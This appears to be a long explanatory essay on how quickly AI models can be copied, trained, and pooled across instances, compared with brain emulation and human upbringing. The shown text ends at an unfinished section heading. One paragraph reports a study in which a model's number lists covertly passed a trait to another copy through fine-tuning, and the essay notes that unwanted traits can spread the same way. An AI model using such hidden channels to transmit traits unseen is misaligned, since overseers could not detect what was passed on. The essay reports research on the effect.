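Inside a data centre, model size matters less than this suggests. A larger model occupies more GPUs, each with its own link, and no GPU has to receive more than its memory can hold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can fill in 1.6 seconds. The H20 GPUs that Xiao and colleagues used have 141 gigabytes and half the bandwidth, so filling one would take 5.6 seconds. Sending a much larger model within a well-connected data centre should therefore still take seconds, unless memory per GPU grows much faster than bandwidth per GPU.

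Jiang and colleagues project that the ratio of transfer time to computation time will grow by a factor of 2.2 every year. GPU arithmetic speed is rising by 42% a year, faster than link bandwidth. New models also use a shrinking share of their weights for each token, so the computation per token grows more slowly than the size of the file. A transfer can therefore take the same number of seconds each year and still take up a growing share of training time.

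### Sending a brain and reading one

An uploaded brain would also be a file. Neuroscientists usually estimate that a human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. In *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a small piece of rat hippocampus and estimated that they come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Because larger synapses tend to be stronger, each synapse could store about 4.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 26). If human synapses are similar, storing the strengths alone would take about 59 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses.

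The file also has to record how the neurons connect. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and identifying one of them takes 37 bits. If the file lists each neuron's outgoing synapses together, each entry needs only the identity of the receiving neuron and the strength of the synapse, which take about 42 bits in total. At the higher count of synapses, the list would take up 5.2 petabytes.

| File | One 1-gigabit line | One 400-gigabit link | 128 such links |
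|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion one-byte weights | 2.2 hours | 20 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Brain, synapse strengths only, lower count | 5.4 days | 20 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Brain, strengths and wiring, higher count | 16 months | 29 hours | 14 minutes |

A working emulation might need more data than this, such as the chemical state of each cell, and nobody knows how much more. But even if the file were a hundred times larger than the higher estimate, 128 links could transfer it in under a day.

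Reading the data out of the brain is far harder. The most detailed method works only on dead tissue, which technicians preserve and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software then traces the neurons from one slice to the next. In 2025, the MICrONS Consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The imaging alone took about six months.

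A human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the same microscopes would need about 600,000 years to image one. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues reported collecting 1.4 petabytes of images from a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would produce 1.7 zettabytes of images, over 300,000 times the higher estimate for the size of the finished file.

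Cheaper methods may bring these numbers down. Tavakoli and colleagues showed in 2025 that they could trace the connections in mouse brain tissue with an ordinary light microscope, which is much cheaper than an electron microscope. They embedded the tissue in a gel and swelled it to about 16 times its original width, making fine structures large enough to see. But someone still has to image the whole brain and correct the software's mistakes.

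A wiring map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs. In 2024, researchers finished mapping an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which control feeding. But they had to treat every neuron as the same simple unit and infer the strength of each connection from the number of synapses. The simulated fly cannot learn. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but as of 2025 nobody had used that map to reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour.

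Hanson's scenario begins after engineers have solved this problem. Someone would have to scan a human brain only once, and each further copy would take minutes or hours to send.

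## How long it takes to train a model for the first time

Raising a person takes about twenty years, and the comparable figure for a machine is the time a developer needs to turn random weights into a capable model. If the training run lasts three to six months, the machine develops 40 to 80 times faster. Twenty years is about 30 million times longer than the 20 seconds it takes to send a trillion one-byte weights over a 400-gigabit link, but that ratio compares a person's development with the copying of a model that has already been trained.

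That advantage comes almost entirely from using many chips at once. Alder, the hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, would train in 58 days on its full cluster but would need about 3,200 years on a single chip from it. About 160 chips would train it in twenty years, as long as a person takes. A single chip also would not have enough memory to train it. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that language models create, puts the memory needed in training at 4 to 10 times the size of the model. For Alder that is 3.2 to 8 terabytes, or the memory of 40 to 100 H100s.

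### How long current runs last

The first Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs in 2017. Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, took about two months on around 16,000 GPUs. Both figures come from a post by the research institute Epoch AI that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. According to the post, training runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and methods behind a longer run might be obsolete before it ended.

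Training runs have been getting longer. Among 38 language models released since 2020, each one of the five largest by training computation when it came out, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every two years. If the trend has continued, a typical frontier run now takes about seven months, and a human upbringing is now only about 34 times as long. The trend is hard to check because the leading companies publish little about their runs.

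Developers of open models publish much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its main run used about six million GPU hours, which would be 61 days on 4,096 GPUs, but its developers think 90 days is realistic with failures and other overheads. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists the stages of a smaller project, which add up to about 41 days.

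| Model | Chips | Time | Twenty years divided by that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Transformer | 8 | 12 hours | 14,600 |
| EngGPT2, all stages | up to 512 | 41 days | 180 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | up to 1,024 | 56 days | 130 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | about 16,000 | 2 months | 120 |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 4,096 | 90 days | 81 |

The ratio means little without some standard of ability, as the first row shows. The first Transformer could translate sentences and do almost nothing else, so its training time should not be compared with a person's first twenty years. Even the later models are an imperfect match for a twenty-year-old, because they are far better at some things and worse at others.

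### Work before and after the main run

Pre-training takes up most of the computation but a smaller share of the time. In the EngGPT2 project, it used 93% of the GPU hours and took 23 of the 41 days of training. Mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, took another week, and fine-tuning and alignment took about ten days. These later stages used far fewer chips, so a large cluster did little to shorten them.

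Post-training also involves more trial and error. The *Olmo 3* team spent about nine days on post-training, and ran each stage several times with different settings before choosing the best result. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability.

The team spent these 56 days applying a recipe it already had. The figure leaves out the research that produced the recipe, including failed experiments. At the largest companies, this research is a big part of the cost. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went on experiments and unreleased models. Testing can add months too. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

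If the whole project takes a year, the ratio falls from 40–80 to 20. But a developer can prepare the data for its next model while the current one is training, and can reuse most of that data later. Adding up every stage therefore overstates the time between one model and the next.

### Whether to count research and evolution

If the development time of machines includes the roughly seventy years of research between the first artificial neural networks and today's language models, then that of humans should include the more than 500 million years that evolution took to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain. A baby inherits the result of that evolution in its genome, much as a training run inherits its algorithm, chips and text from earlier work. Machines seem to develop more slowly than people only if the research is counted and evolution is not. Counting both makes machines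 millions of times faster, and counting neither gives the original ratio.

The right comparison depends on the question. Estimating how soon a developer could train another model by the same recipe requires only the length of the training run and the stages around it. An estimate of how soon a *better* model will appear must also include the research in between. The analogy with evolution fails here because developers change the recipe for almost every model, whereas a child born today has nearly the same genome as one born ten thousand years ago. The experiments that went into a particular recipe therefore count toward that model's development time, but the invention of the Transformer, which every later model shares, does not.

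Models and children also learn from what earlier people wrote. This does not obviously favour either side, but a developer could not have trained a language model in two months without that writing.

### Why adding chips shortens a run only so far

*DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on reducing communication between chips, models the length of a run as the time spent computing plus the time spent communicating:

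run time = C / (n × s × u) + communication time

Here C is the computation the run needs, n is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed, and u is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves. More chips shorten the first part, and if nothing else changed, a developer could finish any run in an afternoon by buying enough of them.

Much of training can be done in parallel. A model writes one token at a time, but in training the whole text already exists, so the model can process every token in a passage at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers, the successive stages of calculation that each token passes through. Reading a passage of 32,768 tokens in training takes 96 sequential steps, one per layer, while writing a passage of that length takes 3,145,728, or 96 for each token.

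The adjustments to the weights are harder to divide up, because each one has to start from the weights that the previous one produced. Each adjustment uses one batch of text, so a run that uses D tokens in batches of b tokens takes D / b steps, which have to happen in order.

Larger batches mean fewer steps and more work to share out at each one. However, a batch serves to estimate which direction the weights should move in, and like an opinion poll it gains less and less from a bigger sample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximation for how much one step improves the model:

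improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b₀ / b)

A batch of size b₀ gets half the maximum improvement. Doubling it gets two thirds, and a batch ten times as large gets 91%.

The critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches give diminishing reductions in the number of training steps. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define it as the batch size at which training needs 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the amount of training data. By this formula, ten times as much data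 allows a batch about three times as large, so the number of steps still more than triples.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They took copies of two models saved at various points in training, trained each copy for another two billion tokens with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. They then trained a model with one billion weights, increasing the batch size during the run. It needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and predicted text slightly better.

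The method used to adjust the weights also affects training time. In *Muon* (2025), the newer Muon method needed 10–15% fewer tokens than the standard method to reach the same quality, and it kept that advantage at large batch sizes.

### How short Alder's run could be

Suppose Alder has 100 blocks of layers, with two large multiplications in each, and trains on batches of four million tokens. These are the typical values that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers about 16.7 trillion tokens in 4.2 million steps.

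Each step passes through all the blocks and then back again, and each multiplication has to wait for the one before. With L blocks and a minimum delay of t_L per multiplication, the run cannot be shorter than:

minimum run time = 4 × L × t_L × (D / b)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a delay of about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 GPU, no matter how small the multiplication, and allow about the same for messages between chips. With t_L at nine microseconds, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds and Alder's run takes at least 4.2 hours, however many chips it uses.

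The developer would run into a different problem much earlier. Splitting the work among more chips gives each of them a smaller piece to calculate, while the amount of data it has to exchange falls more slowly. Eventually the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate the number of machines at which this starts:

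machines = (b × W) / (4 × L × d² × m)

W is the number of weights, and d and m describe the smallest piece of work that keeps a machine busy, which is a d-by-d block of weights applied to m tokens at a time. For a machine with eight H100s, d is about 26,400 and m is about 591. Alder could therefore use about 9,700 machines, or 78,000 chips, before communication slowed it down noticeably. That is nearly four times the size of its actual cluster, and would cut the run from 58 days to about 15.

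If batches of 17 million tokens work as well for Alder as they did for the much smaller models of Merrill and colleagues, its training run could use about 330,000 chips and finish in three and a half days. Past the threshold, extra chips still help but are less efficient. Typically, eight times as many chips would make the run about four times as fast.

These estimates assume ideal machines that never fail, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their results could be off by a factor of ten or more. Still, a developer with enough chips could probably train Alder in days or weeks. Frontier runs last for months mainly because developers who get more chips use them to train larger models.

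Using more chips to train larger models in the same time may stop working so well. For three-month runs, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to start falling at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and think that delays make runs beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finds that training computation grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, starting from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, training runs would reach the first limit in late 2027 and the second in early 2032.

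Better hardware could postpone this somewhat. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, delays ten times shorter combined with much faster links between machines raised the first limit to 5 × 10³¹, while either change alone gained far less. Batch size matters even more. If the largest useful batch grows as fast as the developers of one DeepSeek model reported, the first limit rises to 3 × 10³³, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that assumption rather optimistic.

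### How long a run is worth continuing

Hardware and methods keep improving, so a developer who starts a run today commits to methods that will look dated by the end. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* works out when waiting is better. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and buys its chips at time S. If H(S) is the computation per year that a dollar buys at that time, each dollar yields:

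total computation = H(S) × (T − S)

A training run that must finish by a fixed date can use better hardware if it starts later, but it then has less time to run. If hardware improves exponentially at a rate g, the run does the most computation when it lasts 1/g. At a rate of 0.281 a year, that is about three and a half years, so anyone planning a longer run would do better to wait and buy newer chips.

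Better algorithms make the best training run much shorter, because they give developers another reason to wait before starting. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, which gives a best run of 12/1.4, or about 8.6 months. Epoch's uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The Longest Training Run* also includes growing budgets, which shorten the best run further because a developer who waits has more to spend. Epoch has since given budget growth less weight, because developers can add new chips partway through a run.

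Frontier training runs should reach this limit around May 2027 if they keep getting longer at the current rate, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can maintain that growth only by adding chips faster.

Faster progress in AI would make the best training run shorter. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the limit on a run's length would fall to about four and a half months, and a human upbringing would be 52 times as long as that limit, up from 28 times.

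### Reaching the same quality sooner

Each year, algorithms improve threefold and hardware improves 1.35-fold, which together make a model of fixed quality about four times cheaper to train. If Alder's developer spent the same money again, training it would take about two weeks after one year and three and a half days after two, instead of the original 58 days. Hardware contributes only about a fifth of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

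The time it takes to train a model to a given level of ability can therefore fall quickly while training runs for the best models get longer, because developers use the savings to make better models.

The clearest public evidence of the gain from software comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until it predicts a fixed set of texts to a fixed standard. The starting program took 45 minutes in mid-2024, and a year later the record was under three minutes. The hardware was the same, so software made the training about 15 times as fast.

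The contest is a weaker guide to large models. Its model has only about 124 million weights, and entrants tune every detail for one target, so some of their tricks may fail elsewhere. Muon, which became known through the contest, is one of the methods that did carry over. The developers of Kimi K2 later trained their trillion-weight model with a version of it. But Muon's saving of 10–15% in tokens is a small part of a 15-fold gain.

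Anthropic uses a similar task to measure how good its models are at engineering. It gives a model code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. Anthropic's best model in May 2025 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and its best model in April 2026 made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

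This is strong evidence that the models got much better at the task, but training at AI companies did not become 52 times faster. The speed-up was measured against starting code that left a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already worked hard on the code for large runs. The chips in the *EngGPT2* project ran at 21% of their top speed during pre-training, so even perfect code would have sped up the same calculation by a factor of less than five. Any further gain would have to come from doing less calculation.

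Faster retraining to the same quality also matters less than it seems to, because anyone who has the model's weights can copy them. It helps a competitor who doesn't have the weights, or a developer who wants to change how the model was made. It also speeds up experiments, since a researcher who can train a small model in three minutes can try many more ideas in a day than one who has to wait 45 minutes.

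### How much data a child and a model need

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. That is about 25 trillion words. A child hears perhaps seven million words a year at the high end. Someone who hears that many and also reads for an hour a day from the age of eight will have taken in about 200 million words by the age of twenty. The model was trained on about 125,000 times as many.

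Alder's cluster processes about 3.3 million tokens a second in training, so it would finish the seven million words a child takes in each year in under three seconds, and all 200 million in 80 seconds. Machines develop faster than people even though they learn far less from each word. A model that learned as efficiently as a child might need very little training time.

Comparing word counts leaves out what children see. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text that large models learn from. However, much of the visual data is redundant, because what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next. Children born blind still learn to speak fluently, which suggests that sight does not explain most of the difference in language learning between children and models.

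In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round in 2023, reported that the winning models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The winners went over the same text hundreds of times. The tests cover grammar and fairly simple language understanding. No model trained on 100 million words can do the work of an adult, which also requires a great deal of knowledge about the world.

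In a 2024 study, Vong and colleagues trained a small model on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by one child between six months and two years old. Given a common word such as "ball", the model picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So at least some word meanings can be learned from a small part of one child's experience. A toddler can also use those words in sentences, which the model could not do.

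Training a model many times on limited data takes longer than it might seem. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on the same text and found that they did best with unusually small batches. The random variation between small batches seems to keep a model from memorising the text. On a billion tokens, the largest model predicted new text best with batches of 64 passages, far fewer than the 512 or more that developers of similar models have used. A run with small batches on 16 GPUs eventually outperformed one with larger batches on 64.

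Small batches mean more steps, which have to happen in order. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. Getting close to the best possible result would take about 214 passes through the data and 340 million steps. On 6,144 H100s, this would take 22.6 years, about as long as it takes to raise a person. Splitting the model over eight times as many chips would cut the time to about six years, and splitting it further would not make training any faster.

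Min calls this an extreme extrapolation and offers the numbers only as an illustration. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model. But the calculation suggests that plentiful text accounts for much of machines' short development time. When data is scarce and a model has to train on it repeatedly, more chips may do little to speed up training.

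## Experiments on whether copies can pool what they learn

Copying a model spreads skills it already has. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, argues that many copies can also learn different things at the same time and then combine what they learned, so that each copy has all of it.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton explains that engineers build digital computers so that the same program runs on any of them. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets anyone who has kept a model's weights run the model again after its computer is gone. Hinton contrasts this with what he calls mortal computation, in which a low-power analog device could learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does. Its knowledge would be useless in any other device and would be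 lost when that device stopped working. A younger device could learn from it only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

Hinton came to this view while working on mortal computation. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he recalls looking for a way to run language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. In early 2023 he became convinced that digital computation has an advantage brains can never have.

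In a podcast excerpt from CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton explains how copies of a model can pool what they learn. Each copy sees different data and computes how its weights should change in response. All the copies then change their weights by the average of these changes. If they have a trillion connections, they exchange on the order of a trillion bits. In other talks, Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, roughly ten billion times fewer.

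### Whether bits measure knowledge

A hundred bits is a reasonable figure for a sentence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. The trillion bits are the size of the message, not the amount learned. A copy that reads a page it has already memorized would still send a trillion numbers, although it has learned almost nothing.

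There is good evidence that the knowledge in these messages takes up much less room. Ruan and colleagues found that a step of reinforcement learning changes only 1% to 3% of a model's stored weights. When a program marks an attempt at a problem right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit, however many weights the trainer then adjusts. In 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that reinforcement learning worked just as well when they froze the model and trained only a tiny set of extra weights.

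A sentence can also be more useful to an expert than its hundred bits suggest, since a ten-word hint may save them a week. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, summarizing Hinton's 2025 lecture, describes digital models as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. That may be a fair comparison of bandwidth, but it doesn't mean the models gain knowledge millions of times faster.

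Pooling lets a model learn from more text than any one machine could read in the time available, but it does not help the model learn more from each word. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton says that a large language model has about 1% as many connections as a brain but thousands of times more experience.

### How copies combine their changes

Suppose four copies of Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, start with the same weights, and each reads a different batch of documents. For every weight, each copy calculates the change that would most improve its own predictions. This list of changes comes from the gradient. The machines average the four gradients, and every copy applies the result:

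new weights = old weights − r × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

Here M is the number of copies, g₁ to g_M are their gradients, and r sets the step size. All the copies now have identical weights again and can start on the next batch.

If the copies read equal amounts, the average of their gradients is the same, apart from rounding, as the gradient a single machine would have calculated from all the documents. Developers train all large models this way, so Hinton's claim is true for training. He gives GPT-4 as his example.

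A critic in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), asks what happens when training on one copy's data would raise a weight and training on another's would lower it. The copies can average the two changes. If one change is +0.03 and the other is −0.01, both copies apply +0.01. This differs from the change either copy would make alone, but it is the right step for their combined data.

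However, the match with a single machine is exact for only one step. If the copies take a second step before averaging, each calculates that step from weights the others do not have. The longer the copies learn apart, the less reason there is to expect the average to work.

Reinforcement learning pools experience slightly differently. Many instances attempt tasks, and a program scores the results, for example by running the code each instance wrote. One trainer receives the attempts and scores, makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and then sends the new weights to every instance. The instances contribute only text and scores, so there are no separate sets of weights to average.

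To train R1-Zero, released in January 2025, DeepSeek collected 16 attempts at each problem and compared each attempt's score with the group's average. Whatever worked for one instance became more likely for all of them. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The method needs tasks that a program can score, so it suits mathematics and programming far better than work such as advising a client.

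### Training copies at distant sites

In ordinary training the chips exchange data at every step, so they have to sit close together on very fast links, as *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) explains. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023 to avoid this constant exchange. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the method. Each site trains its own copy independently for a set number of steps. The sites then average the total changes in their copies and use the average to update a shared model, usually with momentum, which means carrying over part of the previous update. Every site continues from the shared model.

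The original experiments used models of up to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-weight model trained on different kinds of web text and combined their changes every 500 steps. The team measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between, so lower is better.

| Training | Time taken | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 1 | 16.23 |
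| Eight copies, combined at every step | 1 | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, combined every 500 steps | 1 | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8 | 14.72 |

The copies that trained separately for 500 steps at a time did slightly better than those that never separated. They got about 80% of the improvement that a single copy achieved by training for eight times as long. Combining their learning every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 worsened perplexity by only about 3%. But going from eight copies to 64 hardly helped, so pooling has diminishing returns even when communication takes few resources.

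Suppose Alder's developer splits its cluster between two sites joined by a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A training step takes about 1.2 seconds, but sending a full update of 6.4 trillion bits takes 640 seconds. Exchanging full updates at every step would add about 85 years to the 58-day run, while exchanging them every 500 steps would add 62 days.

*Streaming DiLoCo* removes most of the remaining delay in three ways. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, which lowers the peak load on the link. They keep training while the data is in transit, and they store the changes to the model in fewer bits. With four bits per number instead of 16, Alder's exchange would take 160 seconds out of every ten minutes of training, and the chips would not have to wait for it.

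The company Prime Intellect tried a version of DiLoCo on a larger scale in 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on a trillion tokens in 42 days, using up to 112 H100 GPUs on three continents. That required about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/8,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Other published runs across distant sites have also been far smaller than frontier runs.

In DiLoCo, a slow or broken site holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes keeping thousands of chips almost perfectly synchronised as a growing problem for ordinary training too. The new version lets each site work at its own pace and send its changes to a central synchroniser when ready. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method was used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits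 per second. The training used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronised training and matched the quality of training in a single data centre. The guide also reports a 20-fold gain in speed. Accounts differ on which method that compares with, but it does not mean that training was 20 times faster than in one well-connected data centre.

Another approach keeps exchanging data at every step but sends less of it. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version was substantially faster than full exchange and reached a similar validation loss (error on text held back from training).

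It is less clear whether learning apart does damage that shows up only after fine-tuning. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes a test of DiLoCo on a small open-source chatbot. The model predicted text about as well as one trained in the ordinary way, but after fine-tuning it scored worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, even when the fine-tuning was done in the ordinary way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), however, reports that its method does not hinder post-training, with results from models of several sizes. DiLoCo's inventors ran those tests and knew how to tune it, which may explain part of the disagreement. Model size may also contribute, because the penalty for using several copies shrinks as models grow.

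### Merging copies after they have finished

DiLoCo brings the copies back together thousands of times during a run. Merging is more ambitious because it combines models only after each has finished learning. When two models start from different random weights, averaging them usually produces a model that can do almost nothing. A network's units have no fixed order, so the unit that responds to French verbs might be number 12 in one model and number 907 in the other. Averaging unit 12 across both models would then combine the French verb unit with an unrelated one.

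Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that a program can sometimes rearrange the units of one network to line up with those of another. They could then average two separately trained image classifiers with no loss of accuracy, but only when the networks were very wide, and the method failed on other networks. Copies of one model start with their units already lined up, which is why Hinton insists on copies of *exactly* the same network.

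In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested how early in training a network can be copied if the copies are to be averaged later. They made two copies of an image classifier at different points in its training, then finished training each copy on the same images in a different random order. Averaging the two copies' weights gave a much worse network than either copy if they were made at the very beginning, but one as good as either if they were made 3% of the way through training. A larger network on a harder task had to be trained about 20% of the way before it was copied. Early training seems to settle the general layout of a network, and copies that share this layout can then learn separately and still be averaged.

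Pre-trained models are well past that point. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of a large image model with different settings and averaged the best ones. The result got 90.94% of images right on a standard test, slightly more than the best single copy. But all of the copies had learned the same task, so each had learned little that the others hadn't.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of one model, each on a different task, such as reading house numbers or recognising car models. They subtracted the original weights from each copy to isolate what it had learned, then added these differences together. Models that combined two copies kept about 99% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the model that combined all eight kept about 91%.

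The loss grows because different tasks need different values for the same weights, and addition cannot produce values that suit them all. Averaging gradients during training handles this conflict much better because each copy's next step can adjust to the compromise, whereas merging allows no such adjustment. Prateek Yadav and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models merge more successfully, in tests with up to 64 billion weights, so the losses may be smaller for today's biggest models.

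If 125,000 instances of Alder each studied a different profession for a year, their owner could therefore not pool what they learned by averaging the instances. Training one model on everything they had seen and done would lose much less.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can have different weights and even different designs. Hinton, who helped develop distillation for digital computers, says mortal computers would have to rely on it.

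In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained ten speech recognition models separately and averaged their predictions, which were right for 61.1% of short stretches of sound, compared with 58.9% for a single model. They then used distillation to pool the ten models' knowledge in one new model, training it to reproduce the averaged predictions. The new model scored 60.8%, keeping more than four fifths of the gain from using ten models.

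The student learned from the teachers' full probabilities, which contain much more information than the answer alone. For example, if a teacher gives a sound a 70% chance of being "b" and a 25% chance of being "p", the student also learns that the two are easy to confuse. A student learning from a language model is often trained only on the finished text, which conveys at most about 17 bits per token if the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens.

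Text can still transfer a great deal. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller "student" models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1. The same small model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%, so a student also needs enough capacity to learn what it is taught.

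The examples also have to cover the skill being taught. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the results about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mainly picked up its confident style and were no more factually accurate than before. Distillation is also slower than copying or averaging, because the teacher model has to generate the examples and the student model has to train on them.

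Copies of the same model also have an unexpected advantage in sharing what they learn. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write nothing but lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. When models are closely related, training one on the other's outputs evidently changes its weights in ways that a reader of the text could not detect, and unwanted traits can spread the same way.

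### Instances that forget

All these methods involve a trainer that changes the weights, which ordinary instances at work don't have. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." The critic in OhmyNews objects that this gives the public a false picture. The objection is right for deployed chatbots, since their weights stay fixed in use. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is reading notes from earlier conversations.

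Instances can share such notes. If one finds that a program fails on leap years, it can write this down, and thousands of others can read it within seconds. But written notes are the same slow channel that people use, with the same limits, and every instance has to use part of its context to hold them.

Training a network on new experience can make it lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the first. Adjusting a weight to fit new data can damage whatever else depended on that weight, and the damage can't be detected from the new data alone.

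Language models can forget severely when they learn new facts. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could already answer. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights. Their own method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only the slots it uses far more for the new facts than for other text. The score then fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

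Trainers who still have the old data can avoid much of the loss by mixing some of it back in. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training models of up to ten billion weights on new text, with old text making up about 5% of the mix when the two were similar. The models did about as well as ones retrained from scratch on everything, with much less computation. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning erased less of a model's earlier ability than imitation did for the same gain on a new task, apparently because it strengthens answers that the model already gives sometimes.

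A company that retrains a model centrally can therefore manage forgetting, because it has the old data and can test for the damage. Forgetting is a much bigger obstacle for an instance that learns alone on the job.

### Products that retrain on their users

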